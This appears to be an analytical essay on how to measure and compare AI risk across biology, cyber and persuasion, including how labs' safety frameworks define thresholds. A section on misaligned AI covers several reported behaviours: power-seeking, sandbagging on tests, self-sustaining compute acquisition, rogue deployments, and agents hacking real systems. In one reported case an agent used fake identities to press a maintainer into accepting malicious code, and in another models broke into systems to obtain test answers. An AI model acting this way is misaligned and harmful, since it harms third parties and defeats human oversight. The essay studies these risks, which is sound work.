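A single number is easy to communicate and act on. *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) describes the growing popularity of such summaries, noting that a Google Scholar search for "risk index" returned 980 results for 2001 and 4,460 for 2011. A government dividing a budget between biology and cyber has to weigh them against each other, and if it publishes a formula, critics can at least see the weights.

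*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) makes the classic argument against using a single number. It objects to defining risk as probability times consequence because this treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as the same thing. It instead defines risk as the full list of what could happen, with the likelihood and consequences of each possibility.

The invented domains illustrate their objection. With AI, A has an expected harm of 30 units a year but a 97% chance of no harm in ten years. B has an expected harm of 300 units a year and will suffer close to that every year. A government might prepare for A by stockpiling emergency supplies and deal with B through ordinary policing, even if the two had the same expected harm.

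Kaplan and Garrick also let analysts keep different kinds of damage separate. For example, an analyst could estimate the chance that an attack both kills more than 100 people and costs more than $1 billion, without deciding how many dollars a death is worth.

The National Research Council considered a similar question, whether the Department of Homeland Security could put all its risks on one scale. It judged that terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk" and recommended comparing them without a common unit. But it was more optimistic about using a single model to choose between ways of reducing risk.

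That distinction also applies to AI. If two safeguards reduce the success rate of the same biological attack, analysts can tell which prevents more harm without knowing the harm per success, because it is the same for both. To choose between a biological safeguard and a cyber one, they need to know the harm per success in both domains.

Instead of a single number, a comparison can give a profile of all four measures for each domain, with a range for each measure. All four rely on some estimate of success, so they would not be independent evidence. If A's success probability with AI were 0.006 instead of 0.003, its uplift ratio would double, its cost per unit of harm would halve and its added harm would rise from 20 units to 50. A profile also makes it easy for a company or campaigner to quote only the measure that suits them, unless everyone agrees in advance which one will be decisive.

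Jackson and colleagues favour comparing results from several risk models. They argue that agreement on the order of priorities can matter more than agreement on exact values, and that disagreement helps identify the most important assumptions. They add that the evidence needed depends on the decision. Setting a safety threshold may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, while rough estimates may be enough to decide which safeguard to work on first.

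It is probably best to publish the profile and calculate a single number only for a specific decision. That number should come with the values at which the decision would change. In the invented example, an analyst would report that B has the most added harm unless the average success in A does more than 50,000 units of damage. Anyone who disagreed with the ranking would then know which estimate to challenge.

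## What changes when the AI itself is the actor

Most of the measures so far assume that a person wants to cause harm and a model helps. Another worry is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could cause harm on its own. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the usual argument that some misaligned systems will seek power over people because power is useful for almost any goal, that this will continue until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Critics dispute several of these steps, but testing any of them requires measuring what an AI could do without a human user.

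### The missing human baseline

If the AI is the attacker, there is no attack without it, so the success probability without AI is zero. The uplift ratio is infinite for any model that can succeed, and the uplift difference equals the model's success probability.

AI companies' frameworks therefore use different criteria for misuse than for misalignment. The table compares Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

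| Company | Yardstick for misuse | Yardstick for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Extra expected harm compared with a world without generative AI | Whether Google can rule out the model significantly undermining human control |
| OpenAI | In biology, help to novices compared with the tools of 2021; in cyber, the attacks a model can automate | Performance compared with expert humans, and ability to avoid detection |
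| Anthropic | In biology, help to people with basic training, or replacement of scarce experts | Whether the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |

Evaluators can replace the missing baseline with another, most commonly a human team. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost. Google's is met if its models could replace any one of its teams working on improving AI, at roughly the cost of that team. Such comparisons show whether an AI still needs people, but they can badly understate the danger. If an elite team could break into a network 40% of the time and an AI could do so 50% of the time, the AI would look only 1.25 times as dangerous. But if the team would never attack and the AI might, the AI accounts for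 all of the risk.

The previous model is a better baseline for a company choosing between releasing a new model and keeping the old one, but the company has to compare propensity as well as capability. Suppose the old model attempts something harmful in 0.1% of its runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while the new one attempts it in 0.05% of runs and succeeds in 40%. The new model attempts harm half as often, but the chance of harm per run doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%.

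A third baseline is the past rate of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses it for automated AI research, which could worsen many risks without leading to one particular kind of harm. Anthropic's threshold is also met if two years' normal progress happens in one year and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A ninefold yearly improvement, for example, would become 81-fold. This threshold is difficult to apply because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

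### Time horizon and cost

Time horizon needs the least adjustment, because testers already measure it on models working alone. The appropriate success rate may be much higher, though, because a criminal can try again after a failed intrusion, while an AI that gets caught may lose its access permanently. If it needed a 99% chance of success, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours could manage only tasks of about two and a half minutes, assuming that b, the steepness of the curve, is 1 and that the curve remains accurate that far from its midpoint.

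A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which human test subjects rarely do. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can subtly underperform when told to. A measured horizon is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and the size of the gap depends on the model's propensities.

The cost of an attack also still applies as a metric when the AI is the actor, but dollars may be the wrong unit, because an AI running on its developer's computers doesn't pay for the computing it uses. Computing capacity is a more natural unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a standard way to count it, converting different chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

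Some of the work still requires people. CSIS suggests asking how many fewer people are needed when AI is used. In one 2026 study it describes, AI models generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses, but this took experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. For an AI acting alone, the number of people whose cooperation it still needs may be a more informative measure than price.

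### Attempts without attackers

In the expected-harm formula, the number of attempts normally depends on how many people want to attack. If the AI is the attacker, computing power sets the limit instead:

maximum attempts per year = computing time available ÷ computing time per attempt

For example, 1,000 chips running all year would supply 8.76 million chip-hours, enough for 87,600 attempts if each took 100 chip-hours. Software that halved the computing needed per attempt would double the number of possible attempts, even with no more people or models trying to attack.

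The limit can also move. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control includes models that can acquire resources while people actively try to stop them. If successful attempts bring in more computing time, the total grows when:

success probability × computing time gained per success > computing time per attempt

If 2% of attempts succeed and each success gains 10,000 chip-hours, an attempt that uses 100 chip-hours gains 200 on average. At a 0.5% success rate, it gains only 50, which is less than it uses, so the effort shrinks. A small improvement in defence could therefore greatly reduce the total gained, but a test of single attempts would not reveal this effect.

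Multiplying 87,600 attempts by an average success rate would still be a mistake, because copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses. Thousands may fail for the same reason, and if defenders discover one, they may block them all.

For a model doing ordinary work, the number of attempts is the number of tasks it runs multiplied by the share in which it misbehaves. *SysAdmin* (2026) estimates one such share by having models manage a simulated computer system and checking for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. After correction for errors by the AI grader, the estimated rates ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The method detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates probably aren't due to the grader missing obvious cases.

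A model that rarely misbehaves in testing may still cause many incidents in heavy use. If it never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would cause 3,000 incidents.

### Counting real incidents

A few incidents in 2026 gave researchers real cases to count outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July evaluation in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Claude Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs. The tenth was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%), and the other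 five models had none in 44 runs.

These percentages are specific to the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Counting actions instead of runs gives a total of 19, but most of these came from one agent's sustained effort.

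A useful incident rate needs to include only the runs in which the model had an opportunity to cause an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed four in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

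*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) calls the incident serious, although AISI found no real-world harm from it. A measure based on deaths or dollars would score it as zero. In several cases, the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

### When the domains stop being separate

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The attack depended on persuasion. A cyber range without people could not have tested that persuasion, and a survey about political opinions would provide little evidence about it.

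Human attackers who use AI also combine skills, but they can supply whatever the model lacks. A misaligned AI has to cover every stage of an attack itself or get people to help. It might persuade someone to give it access to a network or to do laboratory work that requires hands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly groups persuasion, cyber attack and the ability to earn or seize money and computing power as capabilities that could undermine human control.

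Separate scores for each domain can't show how dangerous the capabilities are together. The table compares two hypothetical models by their chance of completing one stage of a plan in each domain, assuming the stages are independent.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion stage | 50% | 10% |
| Cyber stage | 50% | 90% |
| Biology stage | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success if the plan needs all three | 12.5% | 4.5% |
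| Chance of success if any one is enough | 87.5% | 95.5% |

Models X and Y have the same average, but X is more dangerous when every stage is necessary, because Y is limited by its weak persuasion and would barely benefit from better cyber skills. Y is more dangerous when the stages are alternatives, because its weakness in persuasion would hardly matter if it could get the same access by hacking. Evaluators therefore need to know how the stages fit together, or to test the whole sequence with people playing the targets.

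METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment combined what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

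### Power as a unit of harm

METR's outcome is closer to a measure of control than of damage. The argument for measuring control is that deaths and financial losses may come too late to serve as a warning. In the power-seeking argument, the AI gains power before the catastrophe happens. An AI could take over many computers or influence how its successors are trained without harming anyone. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to find answers to a test. The access they gained matters for future risk whether or not the repairs were expensive.

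Expected harm could in principle include sabotage by an AI. If sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people from 1% to 2%, it would add ten million expected deaths. But nobody can reliably estimate a rise like that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades such risks in words. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and misalignment that is unknown, severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". Readers can rank those grades, but they can't add them to deaths from a biological attack.

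The main objection to measuring power is that it has no agreed unit. Evaluators could count computing capacity, money, accounts or people following an AI's instructions, but they have no standard way to convert one into another. Even if they count only chips, 1,000 that a company can switch off in a minute may give an AI less power than 100 that nobody can find.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) discusses a formal measure of power called "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can transmit to the state of its surroundings. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits. The measure doesn't account for what is at stake, so choosing among eight colours for a website scores three bits and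 deciding whether a country has electricity scores only one.

Empowerment is also hard to compute. The paper proposes a different metric, based on how wide a range of goals a person can achieve given what they know about the AI's behaviour. This avoids deciding which goals matter, but it requires a model of what everyone can do and what would result, and nobody has such a model for a whole society.

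It is also unclear whose power a metric should count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) calls it debatable whether an AI gaining power is a problem if people gain power too. People also often hand over control willingly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A metric that only counts the systems an AI runs would not distinguish useful automation from a hostile takeover.

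The Singapore Consensus defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This suggests measuring how hard it would be to regain control, and evaluators could estimate how long that would take, what it would cost and how likely it is to work. Security teams can rehearse regaining control of a network, but not of a government or an economy.

Any such measure would be hard to validate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares a "loss of control score" with how often models fail in contained scenarios, for example by pursuing a hidden goal or working with other AIs to get around restrictions. The scenarios are simulated because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. A high correlation would show that the score predicts failures in those scenarios, but it would not show how much power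 an AI would gain from a failure outside them.

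## Whether any measure has been used for all three domains

No published study appears to have measured persuasion, cyber and biological capability in the same unit. Several organisations have instead described the danger in each domain with the same words, such as "severe harm", or sorted models into the same ordered levels, such as low to critical. Using the same words shows that a company wants to hold each domain to one standard, and the common levels let it apply the same rules in each. Neither approach can show that a model adds twice as much danger in one domain as in another, because that requires measuring both in the same unit.

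### Google's shared wording

On paper, Google uses a common measure for all three domains in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches a "critical capability level" for weapons, cyber attack or harmful manipulation when its abilities could result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. For all three domains, the baseline is what would happen without generative AI.

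However, Google gives no number for "severe". One evaluator could take it to mean 1,000 deaths in biology and another $1 billion of damage in cyber, and nobody could tell from the framework whether they were applying the same standard.

The rest of each definition differs too. For weapons, the model has to help people with low to medium resources. For cyber, it has to help with high-impact attacks, whoever the attacker is, so a model that helped only a well-funded state could reach the cyber threshold but not the weapons one. The manipulation threshold depends on whether the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, not on whether it helps an attacker. Google calls this threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

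Google also has a lower "tracked" level for weapons, which covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches it needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. Cyber and manipulation have no such level, so the same expected harm could trigger a formal assessment for weapons but not for the other two domains.

Google recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach any of the three critical levels. It calls this "Security level 2+", adapting RAND's scale for protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. The level includes defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

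Google justifies the shared security level with a different argument in each domain, so the level doesn't show that Google expects equal harm from all three. A stolen model could do great damage in the weapons domain, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. State hackers might want a model with strong cyber skills, but defenders could respond with automated defences. Harm from manipulation would build up more slowly, and society could defend itself in other ways.

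When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers how often related incidents have happened and how serious they were. There have been so few biological attacks that the same procedure relies much more on judgement in biology than in cyber. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

### The European Union's list of risks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, also covers all three domains. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories have to assess: weapons, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes both weapons and cyber attack in terms of lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact when they succeed, but describes manipulation in terms of distorting people's beliefs and behaviour.

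The code does not rank the four risks or set a common unit for them. Each company defines its own tiers for each risk, which must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities. It must also estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, but it can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a range of probabilities and euros. A company could compare the risks directly if it gave probabilities and euros for all of them, but it could not compare manipulation with cyber risk if it described the first as "moderate" and the second in euros.

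### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), has the same four levels of risk for cyber, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The table summarises the definitions for the first three.

| Level | Cyber | Weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps mainly with tasks other than programming, such as translation | Helps no more than textbooks or search engines | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
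| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they need | Helps existing experts make a known threat | As persuasive as typical human-written content |
| High | Develops valuable attacks on well-protected targets unaided, or carries out a detailed attack plan unaided | Helps people with basic training make a threat, or lets an expert develop a new one | As effective as a "country-wide change agent" |
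| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Helps anyone make a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

The levels have the same names in each domain but different criteria. "Medium" depends on working time in cyber, on uplift for experts in weapons, and on a comparison with human writers in persuasion. The persuasion levels also take cost into account, because OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce content at nearly zero cost that would otherwise take people a lot of work. OpenAI compared a medium-level model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

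The levels still mattered, because the same rules applied to each domain. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. In one of the framework's worked examples, a model has high persuasion risk. OpenAI would withhold the model until safeguards lowered the risk to medium, and would protect it from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation campaigns.

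Under these rules, OpenAI treated high risk in persuasion as equivalent to high risk in weapons, at least for decisions about release. It gave no estimate of harm to justify this, and described its risk levels as speculative.

Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, which seems to go beyond OpenAI's definition of medium. But some levels would have been difficult to test. OpenAI did not explain how to tell whether a model was as effective as a country-wide change agent. Such a person's influence may depend as much on fame, trust and an organisation as on skill with words, and a test of single conversations would miss the first three.

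OpenAI's proposed persuasion tests included whether people donated to charity, installed a browser extension or entered their login details on a phishing site. These actions are closer to harm than changes in opinion are. The phishing test also shows how loosely the domains are defined, since *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* counts phishing as cybercrime.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for the capabilities it tracks:

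- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm
- the harm would be severe
- the outcome would not be possible at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker, with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

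The definition of severe harm largely explains the result. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A manipulated election might lead to either, but neither unit measures the harm of the manipulation itself. Persuasion also fits the second criterion poorly. Researchers can measure changes in opinion very well, but no one has shown that those changes closely track the potential for severe harm.

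The last criterion is more debatable. Effects on opinion usually fade over months, which suggests that the harm is neither immediate nor permanent. But a country can't easily rerun an election after discovering that a campaign changed the result. How well persuasion meets this criterion depends on whether the harm is the changed opinion or the resulting decision.

The definition also implies a rough exchange rate between deaths and money. If 2,000 deaths are as severe as $200 billion of damage, each death corresponds to $100 million. That is five times the figure implied by the California and New York laws and 12 times the one Righetti used. At that rate, the 6,000 extra deaths a year that Righetti's reviewers estimated for biology would correspond to $600 billion, almost nine times the $67.9 billion estimate for cyber. OpenAI presents the two figures only as minimums, but using them to compare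 domains would require an exchange rate.

OpenAI now manages persuasion through rules about use instead of a capability threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These steps may reduce harm, but they don't produce a rating to compare with the ratings for biology and cyber.

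In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for areas that need more study before it can track them. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

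Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent OpenAI models had already reached medium risk for persuasion. The old rules allowed OpenAI to release models with a medium rating, so the update did not free those models from any restriction. It did remove a barrier that a more persuasive model might have met later.

At the same time, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its day-to-day work under the framework. The high and critical levels remain for biological and chemical weapons, cyber, and AI that improves itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the critical level in cyber. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating in September and described GPT-6 Astra as the company's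 first model to reach that level.

OpenAI uses "high" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" for those that create a new kind of threat. Because the difference is partly about novelty, a model rated critical in cyber isn't necessarily more dangerous there than in a domain where it is rated high. For example, a model that made a known type of biological attack ten times as likely could still be rated high, even if it added more expected harm than a model that made a new type of cyber attack possible.

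OpenAI plans further changes to the framework. Its August announcement is about monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion.

### The Shanghai zones

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has rated models in all three domains on one scale. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports tests of 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers in seven areas of risk, and sorts the results into three zones:

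- in the green zone, developers can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it
- in the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release
- in the red zone, they should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk

A "red line" is an outcome that the researchers consider unacceptable, and a "yellow line" is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. They set the lines by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which capabilities would make that harm possible. The lines therefore reflect some of the conditions outside the model that a test score omits. But they are specific to each domain, so a model just over the yellow line in persuasion is not necessarily as dangerous as one just over it in cyber.

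No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line in cyber, but most did in persuasion because they could influence people effectively. In biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and thought a firmer conclusion would need a more detailed study of the threats.

Persuasion and hazardous biological knowledge both get three dots out of six in the summary table, but for different reasons. The persuasion rating is based on an observed effect, while the biology rating reflects uncertainty about what the models could do. The two cyber tests get two dots. Someone who saw only the dots might conclude that persuasion and biology were equally dangerous and cyber less so, but the researchers did not compare expected harm between any of the domains.

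The cyber result is also out of date. The newest models in that edition included OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far weaker than the models that have since broken into AISI's hardest network.

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It updates the results for cyber and persuasion but not for biology, so anyone comparing all three domains would have to combine results from different generations of models. Its summary table has no column for risk zones.

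The newer persuasion tests measure how well models persuade other models. This is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers and is relevant to systems in which AI agents work together. The researchers also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced their opinion shifts by up to 62%. But a model's stated opinion may not respond to an argument as a person's would, so these results can't simply replace results from human participants.

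In cyber, the researchers expanded a set of simulated attacks to 32 environments. They also use hacking challenges to assess "uplift", but the models attempt these alone, so the results are not comparable with the uplift found in biology trials.

The laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, have since produced version 2.0 of the framework behind these assessments. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, version 2.0 has red lines for cyber attack, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The two organisations adopt these red lines for models that anyone can download, but recommend acting at lower capability levels because developers can't restrict or withdraw such models after release.

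They also add society's resilience to the three factors used to set the lines. This could matter a great deal when comparing domains, because equally skilled models may do very different amounts of harm if society has strong defences against one threat but not the other. How a developer releases a model can also change the danger. If a model is downloadable, for example, users can strip out the labels that identify AI-generated content, which makes large-scale manipulation cheaper and harder to trace without making the model more persuasive.

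### How close researchers have come to a shared quantity

Uplift is the closest to a shared measure, because researchers have measured some form of it in all three domains. Three of the experiments report success rates, so uplift can be calculated the same way for each. AI added 42 percentage points in phishing (over a generic email) and 7.6 in the persuasion quiz, while novices in Active Site's biology experiment did 1.4 points worse with it. But the experiments had different baselines and differed in how directly their outcomes could lead to harm. A quiz answer harms nobody, while a click on a phishing email may give an attacker access to an account.

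A fairer comparison would use the same type of user and the same baseline in all three domains. For example, researchers could give people with basic training internet access, either alone or with a model, then record how many complete a harmless laboratory procedure, break into a test network or collect a set number of petition signatures. No one seems to have run such a trial.

Of the three domains, only cyber has its own estimates of expert working time. METR's comparison across domains covers biology only as part of a general set of science questions, and none of its benchmarks tests persuasion.

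Biology is the domain missing from the cost estimates, which cover only persuaded voters and simulated thefts.

Researchers have estimated expected harm for cyber and biology but not for political persuasion, whose harm also couldn't be expressed in dollars for Karnofsky's common threshold. Google's manipulation threshold therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has published a way to calculate.

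The table shows the strongest kind of evidence for each measure in each domain. "Measured" means researchers obtained a result from a test or experiment, though often for a narrow task. "Estimated by experts" means the figure depends mainly on judgement. "Worded only" means a policy uses the measure without a number. "Absent" means there is no such figure.

| Measure | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
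|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift over a human baseline | **Measured:** *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*; Zhang and colleagues | **Measured:** Wan and colleagues; Heiding and colleagues | **Measured**, with AI replacing the human persuader: Schoenegger and colleagues; Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Expert working time | **Absent** as a separate figure: METR's science questions mix biology with other subjects | **Measured:** AISI; Peters | **Absent:** METR's comparison has no persuasion tasks |
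| Cost of achieving a given harm | **Absent:** Active Site's trial gives only novices' hours | **Measured** for simulated theft: Xiao and colleagues | **Measured** per persuaded voter, assuming how many stay persuaded: Chen and colleagues |
| Expected casualties or damage | **Estimated by experts:** Righetti; Forecasting Research Institute | **Estimated by experts:** *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*; *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | **Worded only:** Google |
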